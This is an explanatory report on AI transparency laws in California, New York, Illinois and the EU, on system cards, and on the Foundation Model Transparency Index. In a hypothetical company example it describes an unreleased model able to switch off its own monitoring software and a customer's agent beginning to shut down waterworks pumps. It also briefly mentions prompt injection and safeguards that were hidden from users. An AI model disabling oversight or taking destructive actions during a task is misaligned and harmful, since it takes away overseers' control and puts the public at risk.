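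Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI safety law on 6 July (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

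| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Public receives | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents in some cases | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
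| Regulator receives | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Full safety framework; safety reports; reports of serious incidents; technical documentation on request | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; statement of ownership | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Which regulator | Cal OES | AI Office | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports |
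| Businesses building on the model receive | What the public receives | Documentation of their own | What the public receives | What the public receives |

*California § 22757.12* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they look for catastrophic risks, when they bring in outside assessors, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they respond to incidents. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Developers can meet the reporting requirement with a system card that contains this information.

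Developers report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, California's emergency office, and members of the public can report them too. Developers also send it summaries of risk from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A companion provision allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

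Under SB 53, California's regulator does not receive a fuller version of what the public reads. A company that removes a passage from its published framework has to keep the original, but it doesn't have to send it to Cal OES. So when a company releases a model, state officials and the public start with the same summary of its dangers. For internal use, the public can read how the company says it assesses the risk, but only Cal OES receives the findings.

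European officials can see much more, though they have to ask for some of it. *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of their models and give it to the AI Office on request. *Annex XI* lists the contents, which include the model's design, the sources of its data, and the computation and energy used in training. For models that pose systemic risks, the documentation also covers the developer's tests and their results. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may ask only for what they strictly need at the time.

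The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to keep these records, sets different levels of precision for different readers. The AI Office can ask for the training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude, and businesses that build on the model get neither figure. Those businesses see a range for the number of parameters, while the AI Office can get the exact number. Of the form's readers, only the AI Office can therefore properly check whether the parameters, data and computation are consistent with each other.

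Businesses that build on a general-purpose model don't have to ask for its documentation. A company that turns such a model into a tool for ranking job applicants has legal duties of its own, and it can't meet them without knowing what the model does badly. Article 53 requires the documentation to give such companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. However, the minimum in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is mostly technical. It covers intended tasks, formats, licences and the type and origin of the data, but not the results of safety tests.

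The AI Act guarantees the public one document about every general-purpose model, a summary of its training content. The Act also requires developers to respect copyright, and authors can use the summary to look for signs of their work. Safety documents go mainly to officials, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework without redactions and report how they have assessed and reduced each model's risks. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The Code requires public summaries of these documents only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

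California and the EU have made almost opposite choices about what companies must publish. SB 53 requires a summary of a model's catastrophic risks and does not mention its training data. The AI Act requires a summary of the training data, while most of the evidence on risk goes to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) draws the same contrast between California's public reports and the EU's disclosures to regulators. A citizen would learn more about whether a model is dangerous under California's rule, although a novelist trying to find out whether it was trained on her books would do better under the EU's.

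The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's SB 53, but it requires companies to describe their safety practices "in detail", which SB 53 does not. Companies also need the agreement of New York's new office to report on any schedule other than quarterly. Large developers must tell the office who owns them, which would help officials find who is responsible for a company that has failed or changed hands.

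Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, an independent auditor examines each large developer every year and can read the full text of any document the company has published in redacted form. The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the state receives the same redacted copy. The state and the public therefore rely on a private auditor to tell them whether the redacted text supports what the company has published. New York dropped a similar requirement before its law was final, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

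The Senate's version also requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This small provision would help researchers compare companies over time.

Published documents help people outside the state that requires them, because anyone can read what a company posts online to comply with California's law. The New York law will therefore add few public documents in January and will mostly give a second state its own confidential reports. But an official in Ohio, whose residents use the same models, receives no confidential reports under any of these laws unless another government shares them.

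### Five facts about one company's models

Suppose a company called Corbel is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply to it, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It sells a model, Corbel 4, in both California and Europe. Its engineers use an unreleased successor, Corbel 5, to write software. The company knows that:

- In a safety test, Corbel 4 broke into six out of ten mock hospital networks without human help.
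- Training Corbel 4 took 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Some of its training data came from customers' conversations with an earlier chatbot.
- Corbel 5 can switch off the software that monitors it, according to an internal assessment of catastrophic risk.
- A customer's AI agent, running on Corbel 4, began to shut down the pumps at a waterworks. An operator noticed and stopped it in time.

| | Public, under California law | Cal OES | Public, under EU law | Businesses building on the model, under EU law | AI Office |
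|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital test | Summary of the result | Nothing more | A summary in some cases | General account of capabilities | Results and methods |
| Computation | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | 3.0 × 10^26, on request |
| Customers' conversations | Documentation, under a separate law | Nothing more | Summary of training content | Category of data | Category, and on request how Corbel collected it |
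| Corbel 5 assessment | Nothing before release | Summary | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing until release is near |
| Waterworks near miss | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps, indirectly |

California requires Corbel to publish a summary of the hospital test. Corbel could leave out the figure of six out of ten and write only that the model exceeded the company's threshold for cyberattacks. A hospital manager who read this would still know to speed up security updates. The AI Office can find out what the mock networks were like and judge whether a real hospital would have resisted the attacks better. A hospital in Lyon benefits from both regimes, since its staff can read the summary published in California and the AI Office can investigate the details.

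Only the AI Office can require Corbel to tell it how much computation a model used. Readers might infer a minimum from California's SB 53, which covers only models above 10^26 operations. Most people lose little by not knowing the exact figure, since a parent or a hospital manager could do nothing with it. Researchers who track energy use or the pace of AI progress lose more, and would have to estimate the figure.

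The public in both California and Europe can learn something about the customers' conversations. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) doesn't require this disclosure, but it notes that an earlier state law makes developers post documentation about their training data online. In Europe, businesses that build on Corbel 4 receive a form with a ticked box for "user data", and the AI Office can ask how Corbel obtained and selected the conversations. The customers who wrote the conversations have the most at stake. Corbel might not know how to reach them all, so a public notice is the best way to let them find out.

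California's regulator, Cal OES, should receive a summary of the Corbel 5 assessment within about three months, while the model is still inside the company. If Corbel had never assessed the model, it would have had nothing to send, although it might have broken the promises in its own published framework.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Developers must notify the European Commission of their most capable models, according to its guidance, so the AI Office might know that Corbel 5 was coming. It might also know from the forecast in Corbel's framework. But it would probably not see the assessment until Corbel was preparing to release the model, and by then the engineers might have been using it for months.

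People outside Corbel and its customer may never hear about the incident at the waterworks. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and models that deceive their developers, and the agent at the waterworks caused no harm and hid nothing. In the EU, the Code requires Corbel to consider near misses when it identifies risks, and to review its framework if a near miss suggests that the risks have become unacceptable. If Corbel then changes the framework, it must send the AI Office the new version with a note of what changed and why. Officials might learn about the pumps from that note, or only that Corbel has tightened its rules for agents.

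This is probably the worst gap of the five, because the near miss could warn other waterworks without anyone having been harmed. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, has the same gap, since it records harms that happened but not those that somebody prevented. Their scheme would send Corbel's account to the government, other developers and independent experts. Developers could then check whether their own agents would shut down the pumps, and officials could warn every water company in the country without naming Corbel or its customer.

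## Judging public model documentation

Corbel would write almost everything the public could read about Corbel 4, including the summary of the hospital test. A law may specify which documents a company must publish, but the company still chooses most of the wording and the level of detail, so readers need a way to tell an informative document from an empty one.

### From two pages to 319

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. Most models then did one job. A card for a smile detector would show how often it was wrong for younger women or older men, so that potential users could see which groups it worked poorly for. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) groups model cards with datasheets for datasets and IBM's fact sheets, as documents that rely on developers to describe their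 own work.

A system card for a frontier model now covers a wide range of topics. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's newest models, which came out in November. The card starts with a summary of how Anthropic trained the model, followed by tests for the dangers in the company's safety framework, such as help with biological weapons. It also covers METR's report on the model's capabilities and an update on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, harmful requests, influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare.

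The card for Anthropic's June models ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer has read many such cards but skipped parts of this one. The September card had more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), another LessWrong review. Because the cards are so long, most of the public will know them only through reviewers and journalists.

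### One card, read closely

Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 initially went to selected partners.

The *System Card* disclosed a safeguard that users would have struggled to notice. Anthropic had limited how well Claude would help people develop their own frontier models, and the card originally stated that these limits "will not be visible to the user". An engineer who asked for help with training software might have received worse answers without knowing why. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to say that such requests would go to one of its Opus models instead, in line with Fable's other safeguards. The disclosure let outsiders object to limits they could not see, and it may have caused the change, although Anthropic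 could have had other reasons.

Other parts of the card are much harder to check. Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies partly on that rating. But readers can't tell from the words alone whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Readers of the July card also need the June card to follow the assessment.

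Outside readers cannot detect some errors in model documentation. In April, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could hardly have spotted this error, because only Anthropic's records show which model wrote a sentence. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an error Eleos could have spotted because it wrote the findings. Anthropic listed both corrections at the front of the card, which is a reason to trust the rest of it somewhat more.

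The June card also has large gaps. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the model's size, data and computation are consistent with each other.

The Fable 5 card is a record of tests. It came out with the model, so it could not describe how the model later affected users, such as whether it made students lazier or office workers more productive. Readers are unlikely to find that information in the marketing either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for the newest models, opens with achievements such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and discusses safety after performance and science.

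### Scoring companies on openness

A reader can't tell from one model card whether its developer is more open than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford has published since 2023, compares companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computation, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company handles problems.

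The team invited 23 companies to answer the questions in a written report. Only seven agreed, half as many as the year before, so the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more. This process raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

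| Edition | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), researchers (6) | 41 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest result. Transparency probably has declined, but the averages are a poor guide to how much companies changed.

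Much of the rise in 2024 came from the switch to reports written by companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but companies could now reveal things the researchers would never have found. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the questions.

In 2025 the researchers kept nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones, and added 55 new ones. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they deliberately made several questions stricter. For example, a developer used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same documents as before could therefore have lost points.

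The set of companies also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Nine appear in both, and Wan and colleagues give the exact change in score for eight of them. Six fell, by between 2 and 37 points, while IBM rose by 31 and Writer, which also sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. The eight fell by about 6 points on average, roughly a third of the headline drop of 17. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only a little over 20 and pulled down the overall figure. Even the 6-point drop partly reflects the new questions and, for Anthropic and Mistral, that neither wrote its own report this time.

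The best evidence that companies became less open is therefore the specific facts they stopped disclosing, because a change of questions can't explain those omissions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and its energy use. Meta published a technical report describing which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but it published no such report for Llama 4.

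No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2025 study. The researchers finished scoring before SB 53 came into force and before the EU could fine anyone, so the Index can't yet show whether the new laws have made companies more open. The researchers expect the EU's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores.

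### Why IBM scored 95 and xAI 14

Businesses that buy IBM's models to build products take on some of the risk, so they have reason to ask questions. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM also wrote its own report, followed the researchers' sample answers closely, and earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. It published the cost of its Granite model, about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Granite is small compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so IBM probably had less to lose by describing how it made Granite.

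xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Neither wrote a report. Midjourney got no points at all on what goes into its model, and neither company got any on risks. Some of their points came from things that every company in the Index publishes, such as terms of use, a log of changes and a list of prohibited uses.

The researchers check whether a company has disclosed something, so a high score does not mean that its model is safe or its documents are accurate. They sometimes give a point to a company that merely explains that a supplier holds the information. IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data, though no other company in the Index did, so the common excuse that companies cannot do this and stay in business is evidently wrong.

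### Why so little about use and impact

In 2025, the companies averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on impact, compared with 69% on acceptable use policies. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, which is a serious gap because those figures would be useful for studying slow effects on society.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose most where the law or an ordinary product launch already requires it. A launch requires terms of use, for example, but not a count of how many teenagers use the product late at night. Some developers also lack information about how people use their models. IBM and Writer explained that their business customers don't share it with them, and a developer that releases its model's weights can't see what people do with them on their own computers. Google said that effects are difficult to measure. These explanations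 are less convincing for a company that runs its own chatbot and can count its users.

The rise from 15% for impact in the 2024 edition to 29% doesn't show that companies improved, because the researchers replaced all but one of the questions. Even a perfect score would not reveal much about effects on people, because none of the seven questions on impact asks about harm to users. Six ask which products, customers and governments use the model, and the seventh asks for an assessment of its benefits.

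Since releasing GPT-5, OpenAI has added material on mental health to the model's system card. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed much more than Anthropic on this subject, but no question in the Index covers it. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations, which shows what people use Claude for but not how they fare afterwards. OpenAI's addition matters more for designing a rule, because it shows that a developer can update a card once evidence comes in. A law could therefore require an update after, say, six months of use.

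### California's training-data law

A company can publish every document a law requires, and people may still be unable to do what the law was meant to help them do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the required information may not match the law's goal, the rule may go unenforced, and disclosure may not change what companies do. Several of the paper's ten authors also worked on the Index, which the paper criticizes for leaving unclear what each question about data is supposed to achieve.

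The main example is AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Among other things, developers have to describe their sources and state whether the data include copyrighted work or personal information. This is less helpful than it sounds, because it is unclear what a particular person could do with the information.

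| What someone wants to know | What AB 2013 provides | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on my novel? | Whether any of the data is under copyright | A tool to search the data for a given text |
| Are my personal details in the data? | Whether any of the data is personal | The same kind of search tool |
| Do the data represent people like me? | A general description of sources | A large random sample, or all the data |
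| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | Nothing specific | Details of pay and conditions |

A novelist can already guess that a large language model trained on some copyrighted books, but she wants to know whether it trained on hers. Shen and colleagues found no current law that would give her a way to search the data. Even if she could, a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations. Questioning the model wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model may never repeat a line of a book it trained on, and researchers have shown that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them.

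The law became vaguer and narrower in the legislature. Supporters argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into a product, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind systems that assess them. Industry groups objected that the bill would expose trade secrets and that its terms were unclear. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed developers to give ranges instead of exact figures, and limited the law to generative AI. Each change may have been reasonable, but together they made it easy for developers to comply without helping anyone.

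#### Who would enforce it

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The Attorney General can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas breaches of the EU's AI Act can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Private citizens can sue too, but they could not collect penalties and would have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money, so a novelist would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

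That possibility also gives developers a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, which equals the penalties for 600,000 violations of AB 2013 at $2,500 each. Courts might count many violations, but a company that fears a lawsuit from authors would still rationally prefer a vague summary to a candid one.

Shen and colleagues show that American food labels, which advocates of AI documentation often hold up as a model, have much the same weakness. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes challenge misleading claims themselves. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, alleging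 that it exaggerated the pomegranate content of a drink, while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over its own health claims.

Checking AI documents is probably even harder than checking food labels. State governments have few AI experts, while the FDA employs many scientists. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a bottle of juice, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what data it was trained on, so an inspector would usually need access to the data itself.

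#### What companies filed

In the first documents posted under AB 2013, OpenAI gave a short, general account that mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering its generative AI in everything from advertising to YouTube, but acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or privacy.

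xAI sued to block the law instead. It argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak and destroys its trade secrets, and that competitors would benefit from the information more than consumers. The second complaint is awkward for the law's defenders. If the summaries are as vague as OpenAI's, they reveal no secrets, but they don't do much for consumers either.

This was the situation shortly after the law took effect. California could still bring a case or issue a standard form, and later filings might improve. The study also argues mainly from legal texts and examples. It did not measure whether anyone's behaviour changed, so its third gap is more a prediction than a finding.

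### What fact sheets tell a city

A city buying software should have more leverage than a novelist because it can refuse to buy. Local governments in the United States have tried to use this leverage through the GovAI Coalition, which is separate from the research organisation GovAI. The coalition wrote a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of vendors have used it, and the coalition keeps a public registry of the answers.

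Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group.

Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks on this. 22 got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare one product with another.

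One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The meaning of that figure depends on the test. If the vendor asked 50 questions and the system answered 45 correctly, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 5,000 questions and the same score, the range would be about 89% to 91%. Neither range would help a city whose residents ask harder questions than those in the test, or ask them in Spanish.

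The interviews help explain the poor answers. Vendors, especially small ones, saw the public registry as a place to advertise. They also feared that competitors would read whatever they wrote, including what they sent to officials privately, since anyone can request government records. Many had built their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and could not describe training data they had never seen. The gaps in a frontier developer's documentation therefore reappear in every product built on its models.

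Some officials wanted the fact sheets to provide evidence about bias and training data, while one did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. Some found the fact sheets useful for starting a conversation. When a vendor writes that humans review every decision for bias, an official can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend this use and warn the coalition against certifying products based on the answers alone.

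The fact sheets are voluntary, and most of the vendors interviewed had fewer than 50 staff, so the results may not apply to large developers that are legally required to disclose. But they qualify the lesson from IBM. Business customers can make a company more open only if they refuse to buy without an answer, and most of these cities apparently did not require a good one before buying.

### When disclosure has changed conduct

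Research on disclosure laws is much older than AI, and a good deal of it is discouraging. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that such laws produce. Shen and colleagues note, for example, that American home loan borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), doubt that looking inside an algorithm is enough to hold anyone to account, since a person may see how a system works but have no power to change it.

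Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that such policies often fail because the information is poor or companies exploit loopholes. A policy works only if the information changes what people do and companies then change their own behavior in response.

Trans fat labeling is an example of both steps working. The FDA required food labels to list trans fat from 2006, and many manufacturers removed it from their products. Shoppers could compare one number and buy a different product, and manufacturers had substitutes for the fat. The rule had a loophole, because a product with less than half a gram per serving could declare zero.

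After a law required American food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company runs less risk by declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy ended up with fewer foods they could safely choose. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted or personal material is similar, because a company that declares everything protects itself but tells readers almost nothing.

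The evidence for even famous disclosure successes can be doubtful. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in the late 1990s, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the AB 2013 study, later re-examined the data with colleagues and found that a large salmonella outbreak just before grading began had distorted the comparison, and that the evidence did not support the claimed effect.

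Few people read most AI documents, and those who do may have no better product to choose. If every good chatbot was trained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect, a reader who objects has no good alternative. Shen and colleagues recommend a clear purpose for each disclosure, a standard format, and support for the journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret complex documents for everyone else.

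The Index shows that comparing companies can at least change what they disclose. Several published their measures against the theft of model weights because the researchers asked, and eight of the 13 now publish them. The five big American developers in the Index all scored near the middle. To Wan and colleagues, this suggests that the companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no reward for a high one.

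A rule could use that fear of embarrassment by requiring each system card to include one standard figure, such as how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in simulated conversations with a suicidal teenager. Parents and schools could compare products without reading 319 pages, and a developer with a bad figure would have a reason to improve it. Developers would also train their models for the test, so someone independent would have to keep writing new conversations. This would take more effort than asking for "a high-level summary", but it would be far more likely to protect teenagers.

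### How to judge a model document

Someone deciding whether to buy, allow or regulate a model can get a long way with the following steps, even without technical training.

1. Start with the decision. A school that is choosing a tutor can ignore most of a system card and look for evidence about children and learning.
2. Check that the document covers the right model and version, and look for a list of corrections. The product on sale may have different safeguards from the one in the tests.
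3. Find the claim that matters most and look for the test behind it. There should be a description of the questions or tasks, how many there were, what counted as success, the result, and a comparison with something else. If the number is missing, treat the claim as advertising.
4. Ask whether the model could have seen the test questions in training. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed this overlap adequately. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right, it will score 79%.
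5. See who ran the test and who chose which results to publish. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does, so check whether they were free to disagree in print.
6. Look for bad news. A careful developer will have found tests that the model failed and safeguards that people got round. A document without any is more likely to be incomplete than to describe a perfect model.
7. Compare it with the document for the previous model. A test that has disappeared, or a risk rating that has moved, may be more informative than anything in the summary.
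8. Look for what happened after release: how many people use the model, what went wrong, and when the developer will next report. If there is nothing, ask the developer in writing, and make the purchase or approval depend on the answer.

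## Choosing which models and events must be reported

A school can ask a developer what has happened since a model went on sale, but the developer can ignore the question unless a law obliges it to answer. Such a law specifies which developers and models it covers, at what stage of a model's life they must report, which events they must report, and how fast. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, sets these terms as follows.

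| Setting | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers and models | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; the fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Stage | Public report at or before release; confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Events | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
| Speed | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

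Developers must report an event only if it is on the list and the model involved is large enough to be covered. If either criterion is too narrow, serious events can be exempt, even under a rule with a 24-hour deadline and a broad definition of the other criterion.

### Which developers are big enough

SB 53 measures size in two ways. It counts the operations, or single calculations, that computers perform to train a model, and a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 of them is a frontier model. A company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Three imaginary companies show how the measures combine:

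| | Largest model | Revenue | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 × 10^26 operations | $2 billion | Safety framework, full transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports |
| Company B | 3 × 10^26 operations | $50 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports |
| Company C | 6 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | None |

The legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies with less advanced ones. It acknowledged in its findings that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law. Company B's light duties would suit a start-up, but B could also be a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet. Company C has no duties, no matter how capable its model is.

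Computation is a crude measure of a model's danger, but a developer can't avoid knowing roughly how much it will use, even before training starts. If the law covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities in a test, a developer could avoid its requirements by not running the test. Merck, similarly, ran no study designed to measure Vioxx's risk to the heart.

### Claude and the 10^26 line

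In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is a good reason to doubt that the threshold is still set at the right level.

This matters for SB 53 only if Kaplan's figure covers the same training as the law's count. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that Kaplan's figure also includes the training after the main run. The two counts therefore appear to match, so most of the year's Claude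 models seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because one model above the line is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the main duties apply to each frontier model separately, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report or report critical safety incidents for a Claude model below the line, although the law encourages it to report incidents. Anthropic publishes long system cards voluntarily, so the public has probably lost little so far. A more secretive company could publish nothing about such a model without breaking this law.

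The law's count also seems to miss distillation, a common way of making small models capable, in which a developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one on its answers. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^26 operations and the small one took 2 × 10^25. SB 53 counts modifications to an existing model, but the small model is a new one, so the large model's operations probably don't count towards it. The small model could have much of the large one's ability while using a fifth of the computation needed to reach the law's threshold.

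As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold can miss models it would once have covered. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would cut the computation by a factor of three. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and the law covers only models that took more than that. Another threefold improvement would reduce the computation needed to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

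Lowering California's threshold would help for a while. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and that figure is a tenth of California's. If methods improved threefold every year, a tenfold reduction would offset about two years of improvement, since 3^2.1 is about 10. It would also cover some models that are well behind the frontier today.

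Pretraining loss is a closer measure of a model's ability than computation. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. A lawmaker could also use loss to trigger reports, which would still cover equally strong models if better methods let companies train them with less computation.

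Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One problem for a reporting law is that a company could greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code or solve science problems, without changing its pretraining loss. Officials also could not compare results unless every company measured loss on the same text.

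By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10^26 line. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it has to consider, including whether developers can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can tell early and easily whether a model crosses the 10^26 line, but outsiders would struggle to check. A satellite photo of a chip cluster, for example, doesn't show how many operations went into one model. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

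A simple fix would place the duty to report incidents on the developer instead of the model. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it would have to report serious incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. This would cover the smaller Claude models but not Company C, which would need a separate test based on revenue or number of users.

### What counts as an incident

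SB 53's definition of an incident depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
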